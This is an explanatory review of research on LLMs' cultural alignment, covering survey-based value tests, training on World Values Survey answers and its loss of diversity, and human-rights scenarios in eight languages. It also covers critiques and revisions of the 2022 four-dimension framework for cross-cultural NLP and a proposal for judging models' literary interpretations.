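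Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave Hofstede's survey to eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They collected 50 sets of answers from each model with no country named in the prompt, and 50 more for each of six named countries. They then added up the gaps between the model's six scores and the country's, so a total of 90 means an average gap of 15 points.

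With no country named, five of the eight models were closest to the United States. DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model, was the closest of all, at 52. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 were closest to Iran, and Mistral Large was not close to any of the six countries. Naming a country brought seven of the eight models closer overall, by 4% for GPT-4.1, up to 31% for DeepSeek-V3.1, and by more than that for Mistral Large. Llama 3.1 moved 27% further away. Failures for individual countries don't show in these six-country totals. When Luther and Brown asked for French answers, the models as a group moved away from France, and every one ended up closer to the United States.

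*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models' scores for all countries cluster near the middle of nearly every scale, so a model will look aligned with whichever country has middling scores. The results therefore don't show that Llama has Iranian values. The distances also depend on the setup. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025), a companion study of the United States and China, puts DeepSeek-V3 at a distance of 69 from the United States, compared with 97 in the larger study. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested three assumptions behind such surveys, including that cultural alignment is a property of the model rather than of the test's design, and found significant limitations.

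The companion study's results do match those of the food experiment described earlier on one practical point. Naming China in an English prompt brought the models 30% closer to China, while switching the prompt to Chinese brought them 15% closer.

### Training a model on survey answers

If prompting is unreliable, developers could train models on the surveys themselves. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, did this with seven models, again with Hershcovich as last author. They trained on 46 countries and 150 questions from the World Values Survey, and tested on countries and questions the models had not seen in training. They read off the probability $P_{\text{model}}$ that a model gave each answer option and trained it to reduce

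$$\sum_i P_{\text{human}}(i)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{human}}(i)}{P_{\text{model}}(i)}$$

The score is zero when the model's probabilities equal the real shares. For the Andorran figures, a model that puts 97% on "somewhat interested" and 1% on each of the other answers scores 1.92, even though "somewhat interested" is the most common answer. A model that puts 25% on every answer scores 0.03.

Training helped a lot, raising one version of Llama 3's average score from 0.61 to 0.82 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The model did better on familiar questions for new countries (about 0.88) than on new questions (about 0.78).

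Cao and colleagues also tested the trained model with the country in each prompt swapped for a random one, and it still scored 0.79. So roughly four-fifths of the improvement came from learning how people in general answer such questions, and the rest from knowing about the country. All seven models' answers varied less from country to country than people's do. The researchers advise against using language models in place of survey respondents today, and they don't claim that this training would make a general chatbot better aligned.

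Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, examined how this general kind of training affects variety. They told six small models to answer as particular people from 14 countries, such as a Chinese female teacher. They measured alignment as the similarity between the model's answer and the real person's, and diversity as how much the model's answers differed between people from different countries. They then trained the models on other respondents' answers and tested them again.

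| Model | Diversity before | Diversity after | Majority answers before | Majority answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 17.5 | 5.7 | 41% | 48% |
| Llama 3 | 21.6 | 10.0 | 41% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 | 24.5 | 3.9 | 42% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 | 31.2 | 5.1 | 41% | 56% |
| Qwen3 | 21.3 | 10.0 | 39% | 52% |
| Mistral | 26.9 | 5.7 | 40% | 55% |
| Real people | 37.9 | 37.9 | 50% | 50% |

Alignment rose for every model, by roughly 2 to 12 points, but diversity fell sharply. Most of the trained models gave the majority's answer more often than real people do. A developer who looked only at the alignment score would have counted the result as progress.

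The models didn't even follow the majority reliably. Asked how far they trust people of another nationality, 54% of respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the trained models chose "do not trust very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a safe middle option. That explanation looks incomplete, because "trust somewhat" would have scored higher under their own rule (about 0.80 against 0.74). Some people can lose from this, as the Qwen models' alignment with one Nigerian persona fell from 52 to 38 while their average rose.

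The study covers one training method and models of at most nine billion parameters, so larger models or other methods may lose less diversity. The trade-off between alignment and diversity appears when each model is compared before and after training, but the models that gained more alignment didn't reliably lose more diversity.

### An average and a person

A good match with a country's survey answers is evidence that a model can describe the country, which is useful to someone about to move there. It is much weaker evidence of how the model will treat a person from that country. Suppose 70% of the woman's compatriots would tell her to ask her husband about the bank account. A perfectly aligned model would reproduce the 70%, but that figure doesn't determine what the model should tell her.

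Wightman and colleagues compared models with individuals as well as countries. They asked ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 47 questions about values and opinions, and compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in the European Social Survey, which covered 29 European countries and Israel. The models agreed more with people who were richer, better educated or from more Western countries. A person's country predicted their agreement with a model about as well as 15 social characteristics such as education, income and religion, and the two together predicted it much better than either alone. A model could therefore agree well with Poles on average and still agree much more with a Warsaw lawyer than with a farm worker.

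Even a high score with an individual can mean little. Wightman and colleagues score each question as

$$1 - \frac{|a_{\text{person}} - a_{\text{model}}|}{R}$$

where $R$ is the number of answer options. On a five-point question, a model that always chose the middle would score at least 0.6 with everybody on earth. The ten models averaged between 0.58 and 0.75, although some of the questions had longer scales.

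People also rarely put survey questions to a chatbot. *Too Open for Opinion?* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that Hershcovich co-wrote, argues that simulations of public opinion should use free text, partly because it can bring up views the researcher hadn't thought of. Another approach is to ask people what they think of the answers a model gives them. Rystrøm and colleagues point to PRISM, a dataset of preferences that a diverse group of people expressed about their conversations with chatbots, which were mostly in English. Katerina Margatina, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, helped to build it.

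### Human rights in eight languages

Hershcovich returned to the original conflict in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), by Samway, Takagi and colleagues, including Ilias Chalkidis, another author of the position paper. The team used GPT-4.1 to write 144 scenarios in which a government limits a right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as free movement or education. The scenarios varied in severity and in whether there was an emergency. Machine translation into seven more languages brought the total to 1,152. Eleven models responded to the scenarios, and GPT-4.1 rated each free-text response from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

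Most models endorsed restrictions on rights noticeably more in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5 scored 2.8 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. All the models endorsed limits on economic, social and cultural rights more than limits on political and civil ones, and endorsed restrictions more in response to natural disasters than to civil unrest. In a small comparison with four human raters, nine of the eleven models differed significantly from the humans when answering in free text, mostly by endorsing restrictions more. None differed significantly when choosing a number from 1 to 5, so a multiple-choice test would have missed these differences.

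The Hindi result could be an example of either half of the impossible position. Someone who puts pluralism first might see a model adapting to its users, while someone who puts equity first would see weaker support for Hindi speakers' rights. Samway and colleagues didn't compare the answers with Hindi speakers' views, so their study provides no evidence for the first interpretation. If a survey showed that most Hindi speakers favoured a restriction, a model would score higher on cultural alignment for endorsing it, whatever the restriction did to the minority.

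Using the Universal Declaration as the common standard partly answers the question that the 2022 paper declined to answer. Samway and colleagues acknowledge that cultures interpret human rights differently and recommend testing other frameworks, such as the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights.

They also told the models to act as staunch defenders of either individual rights or government authority. In English, this moved the average score by 3.1 points on a 4-point span. Gemma 3, which normally rejected most restrictions, endorsed nearly all of them when told to defend the government. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4 under the same instruction. For most of these models, whoever writes the system prompt (the standing instructions that a user usually doesn't see) influences the answer more than the user's language does.

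## How have other researchers used and criticised the framework?

Some papers cite "Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP" without using its four dimensions. For example, *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) cites it in the first paragraph for the premise that language technology has to work for people of different cultures, but takes its theory of culture from elsewhere. Other papers describe culture in much the same words as the 2022 paper, as the way of life that sets a group apart. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a common definition in the field.

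The framework's premise now has enough support to stand without the 2022 paper. In *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, Bagheri Nezhad (2026) draws on more than 50 papers to argue that covering a language is not the same as serving its speakers' culture. Much of the evidence is newer than the framework. For example, the ranking of models on Global-MMLU, a multilingual set of exam questions, can change when researchers count only the culturally sensitive questions.

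The subject also has its own workshop series, Cross-Cultural Considerations in NLP. Hershcovich gave a talk at the first workshop, held in Dubrovnik in May 2023 (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, eds., *Proceedings of the First Workshop on Cross-Cultural Considerations in NLP (C3NLP)*, 2023). He was also one of eight organisers of *The 3rd Workshop on Cross-Cultural Considerations in NLP* (2025), four of whom had worked on the 2023 study of ChatGPT's cultural alignment. They accepted 17 of 28 new submissions, plus seven papers already accepted elsewhere. The organisers chose representation, cultural harms and social bias as themes rather than the framework's four dimensions, so the workshops are better evidence of interest in the subject than in the framework. That interest has grown fast. In March 2026, Chakraborty and colleagues found over 700 papers from the previous two years that mentioned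 "culture" or "cultural" in the main archive of NLP research.

### Putting the four dimensions to use

Hershcovich's own demonstration of the framework, at the first workshop, is probably the clearest. The slides, *Cultural Adaptation with and of Language Models* (Hershcovich, 2023), apply the dimensions to a recipe for kale chips. Asking for the recipe in ten languages changes only its linguistic form. Asking for it with the ingredients and tools that cooks in each culture normally use changes the common ground. Asking for a dish that belongs to each culture, instead of kale chips, changes the aboutness. Asking why anyone there would want to make kale chips addresses values.

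Adilazuarda and colleagues collected 90 papers on culture and large language models from 2020 to 2024 and labelled each by which of Hershcovich et al.'s dimensions it dealt with. They list only three dimensions, omitting linguistic form and style. They also labelled each paper by its proxy of culture, the measurable thing that stands in for culture in its data, and most of their results come from these labels. Region was the proxy in 37 papers, language in 35, and both in 17.

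Some researchers liked the framework as a way of thinking but found it "hard to instantiate and measure". This criticism is fair because the 2022 paper doesn't provide a measure for any of its dimensions, and the dimensions overlap.

Adilazuarda and colleagues found 55 papers that used a subject, such as food or social relations, as a proxy for culture, and 25 of these dealt with emotions and values. They think one reason is that the World Values Survey conveniently supplies both questions and human answers. They found aboutness "completely unexplored" and couldn't see how anyone would build a dataset for it.

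These counts partly reflect what they excluded. They left out models that handle pictures, so MaRVL, the 2022 paper's best evidence on common ground, was outside their scope. They also left out work that didn't involve large language models. Researchers had studied aboutness in human writing for years but lacked a way to study it in models. Hershcovich's slides cite a 2016 method for comparing topics across languages and a 2018 study of cultural differences on social media.

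### An attempt to measure aboutness

Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025) came close to supplying one in *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, although they present it as a study of curiosity. They took questions that people in 18 countries had posted on Yahoo! Answers and ranked 16 topics in each country by number of questions. They then told six models to take the perspective of each country and rank the same topics by how much they interest people there.

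They compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the gap between the two ranks of topic $i$ and $n$ is the number of topics. Identical rankings score 1, unrelated ones about 0, and reversed ones −1. The smaller of two Llama 3 models scored 0.17. The other five models had negative scores, including −0.22 for GPT-5 and −0.29 for GPT-4o. With 16 topics, a score of 0.17 means that the model typically misplaces a topic by about six places, when random guessing would misplace it by about six and a half.

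Either the models' output reflects almost nothing of what people care to ask, or the human ranking is a poor measure of it. The second explanation probably accounts for much of the mismatch. People's top topics on Yahoo! included arts and humanities, beauty and style, and business and finance, whereas the models ranked family and relationships, and music and entertainment, highly. People in 18 countries seem unlikely to care more about beauty than about their families. The human ranking may depend more on who used the site and how it categorised their questions than on what people care about.

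The design also removes much of what makes aboutness interesting. Borah and colleagues kept only topics on which people in every country had asked questions, so a topic that matters in one culture and doesn't exist in another could not appear. Beer reviews, the 2022 paper's main example, are such a topic. A model's ranking of topics on behalf of Brazil also shows what information it has about Brazilians, but not whether it would mention the things a Brazilian reader wants to hear about.

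Records of what people ask chatbots might be a better source. Keleg (2025), in *LLM Alignment for the Arabs*, from the third workshop, mentions a difference in aboutness in the PRISM dataset, where American participants asked models about abortion more than other participants did. PRISM is too narrow to take the idea very far, though. Keleg counts 51 Middle East residents among its 1,500 participants, and 47 of them lived in Israel.

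### Adding social interaction

Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen (2025) revised the framework in *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*. They credit the 2022 paper with laying "vital foundations", but think that it and the survey by Adilazuarda and colleagues give too little room to social interaction, which anthropologists treat as central to culture. Their scheme has three branches: ideational (what people think and value), linguistic (how they speak) and social (who is speaking to whom, in what setting and for what purpose). They took much of the social branch from Hovy and Yang, whose list of neglected factors predates the 2022 paper.

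The gap they describe is real but smaller than it sounds, since the 2022 paper touches on social hierarchy when it discusses Japanese formality. However, it treats this as a link between style and values. A Japanese-language assistant could know every polite form and still draft an email to a user's boss in the style the user would use with a younger brother. The social branch adds a category for this mistake, which comes from misjudging the relationship rather than from not knowing the language.

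Chakraborty and colleagues arrived at a further set of categories by reading papers and grouping them by the ability each tried to measure or improve. The schemes correspond roughly like this:

| 2022 dimension | Adilazuarda and colleagues | Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen | Chakraborty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic form and style | Omitted | Dialects; styles, registers and genres | Sociolinguistic competence |
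| Common ground | Kept | Concepts; knowledge | Cultural knowledge, in text and in images |
| Aboutness | Kept, with no studies found | No category | No category |
| Objectives and values | Kept | Values; norms and morals | Alignment with surveys; alignment of behaviour; safety |
| Not a dimension | Proxies of culture | Artifacts; relationships; context; communicative goals; demographics | Translation; education; representing cultures computationally |

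Common ground and values appear in every scheme, but aboutness mostly disappears. Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen note that differences in values can lead to differences in aboutness, but values can't be the only cause. Farmers, for example, talk about the weather because they depend on it. The most likely explanation for the empty cells is that both later schemes organise existing work, and hardly anybody has worked on aboutness. The restaurant app could pass tests in every other row and still fail to mention the prayer room.

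Naming a category doesn't by itself lead to research on it. Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen surveyed 127 publications, and their overview of datasets and similar resources has about 40 entries under values but only three under communicative goals.

### Culture as something people do

Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman have a more basic objection to the whole field. They reviewed the limitations that researchers acknowledged in 57 papers from 2022 to 2024. The most common, acknowledged in 40% of the papers, was covering too few cultures. Researchers used nationality as a proxy for culture in 36% of the papers, and in 28% they conceded that their proxy was too coarse to show variation within a group. In another 12%, they worried that a fixed benchmark can't follow a culture as it changes.

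Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman think that collecting more data on more groups would not solve the problem, because these papers treat culture as a set of facts attached to a group. They prefer a view from sociocultural linguistics, in which people create culture as they interact. For example, when an American says "pop" instead of "soda", it suggests they are from the Midwest. Once enough people know this, the association itself becomes part of culture, and a screenwriter can use the word to make a character sound Midwestern. A program that searches the web for statements about what Midwesterners say will mostly collect widely known associations like this one. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman conclude that such programs learn stereotypes, however careful the filtering.

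This is a strong argument against mining the web for sentences about a culture, but a much weaker one against training on what members of the culture write. The Algerian tweets used to train DziriBERT and the Danish text used to train SnakModel are examples of people using their language, and they include few statements about what Algerians or Danes are like.

They also suggest a more modest goal than cultural competence. They argue that much of the field's work makes better sense as localisation, which means fitting a system to particular users and a particular use. The restaurant app's developers would ask whether it helps diners in Padang choose where to eat, which they could find out without first defining Indonesian culture.

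AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, apply a similar view of culture to 20 hand-picked benchmarks. They distinguish benchmarks that treat culture as knowledge, as preferences, as something people perform in context, or as a source of bias. Most of the prominent ones test knowledge or preferences. They also object to benchmarks that equate countries with cultures or let a single annotator stand for everyone in a culture.

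AlKhamissi and colleagues call the 2022 framework an important foundation, but say that it sets out strategy for the field while their own work examines how benchmarks measure culture. (In one passage they credit the four dimensions to "Vijay and Hershcovich (2024)", though elsewhere they cite the 2022 paper correctly.) The contrast is somewhat overdrawn. Hershcovich and colleagues wrote a good deal about measurement, and recommended that dataset makers publish every annotator's label. AlKhamissi and colleagues make a similar recommendation, that benchmarks should record disagreement as information. But Hershcovich and colleagues didn't go through benchmarks one by one, and they were generous to those they liked. They praised MaRVL for letting native speakers choose the concepts, but didn't discuss how well five people can represent all Tamil speakers.

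### How far the paper had already answered its critics

Hershcovich and colleagues anticipated some of these problems. They warned about groups as large as all Spanish speakers and called dialect an important sign of cultural identity, which is similar to the point about "pop". They also called for working with members of a culture, but cautioned that inviting people to participate isn't enough, because researchers have to consider the power relations between everyone involved in collecting the data. They don't assume that a country has one culture, although their remark about the Nordic countries comes close.

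The warning about group size doesn't answer the deeper objection, because it treats the problem as a choice between larger and smaller groups. A nurse in Copenhagen whose parents came from Turkey may speak and joke one way on the ward and another at her parents' table, and she may switch halfway through a phone call. Dividing "Danes" into finer groups would not capture this, because she hasn't changed groups in any way a dataset label could record. Hershcovich seems to have known about this view of culture, since the 2023 slides include "dynamic process through which social meanings are constructed" among culture's characteristics. But the four dimensions offer no way to study such a process.

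The warnings also had little effect on practice. A year later, two of the paper's own authors worked on a study that asked ChatGPT about "an average Chinese". Adilazuarda and colleagues give a practical reason for such shortcuts. They call comparisons between a non-Western country and "the West" sociologically problematic but useful for showing that models serve some people badly. These comparisons seem useful for detecting a problem, but they are less help to a developer who then has to decide what the model should say to the nurse.

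### Judging interpretations

Hershcovich has since moved towards the critics. *From annotation to reasoning* (September 2026), written with the Copenhagen literary scholars Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen, describes culture as "learned, shared, and contested patterns of meaning and practice" and cites Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman on the weakness of national labels. The three associate the 2022 paper with breadth, meaning how many languages, communities and kinds of knowledge a test covers. They now want to add depth, meaning how well a model can explain what an expression does in a particular text.

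Their example comes from Karen Blixen's story "The Supper at Elsinore". Old Madam Bæk reaches Copenhagen after a hard winter journey, and the narrator compares her arrival to entering the "new Jerusalem". The streets described next are ordinary, without the gold and precious stones of the biblical city. On a typical benchmark, a model could get full marks for naming the Book of Revelation as the source of the phrase.

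Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen would ask what the allusion contributes to the portrait of Madam Bæk. A reader could connect heaven with her failing health and approaching death, or find gentle comedy in the idea of her inspecting heaven as practically as she inspects Copenhagen. Both readings can be right at once, so an answer key with one correct option would be useless.

They propose that literary scholars make three separate judgments about a model's answer:

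- **Errors.** Does the answer invent evidence or attribute words to the wrong person? An answer that had Madam Bæk walking on streets of gold would fail here.
- **Support.** How well does the answer connect accurate evidence to its reading, and does it deal with the alternatives? An answer about death should point to the passages on her health and explain why the comic tone doesn't undermine it.
- **Plausibility.** How convincing do the scholars find the reading itself? The readings about death and comedy would each get their own score, since they don't compete. Where readings exclude one another, each scholar would divide 100% among them.

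A scholar who prefers the comic reading could give the answer about death a high mark for support and a middling one for plausibility. The evaluators would keep every scholar's scores and reasons instead of averaging the scores. This extends the 2022 paper's advice about annotators' labels.

Scholars would also challenge the model's readings and see how it responds. The model should get credit for defending a good claim as well as for correcting a bad one, because a model that gives up a sound reading as soon as somebody objects has only learned to agree. A model may also repeat commentary on famous works that it read in training, so the proposal includes less familiar texts and works that the developers have kept out of training.

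The article proposes a plan and reports no experiments. Literary scholars are also an unusual choice to judge cultural reasoning. Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen acknowledge that professional conventions can exclude voices, and they want people to be able to challenge the scoring criteria too. Even so, a model could interpret Blixen well and still misunderstand everyday customs, such as how waiters serve food in a Padang restaurant.

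The team will test the idea in CuRe's *Cultural Reasoning for Responsible Language Model Development*, a project that Independent Research Fund Denmark is supporting from 2026 to 2030. They plan to build benchmarks from Danish literature, student essays and expert commentary, and later to train Danish models with feedback from scholars. The method depends on whether scholars who prefer different readings can agree on which answers are well supported, and the team says this still needs testing. If they can't, the marks for support will mostly reflect which reading each scholar prefers.
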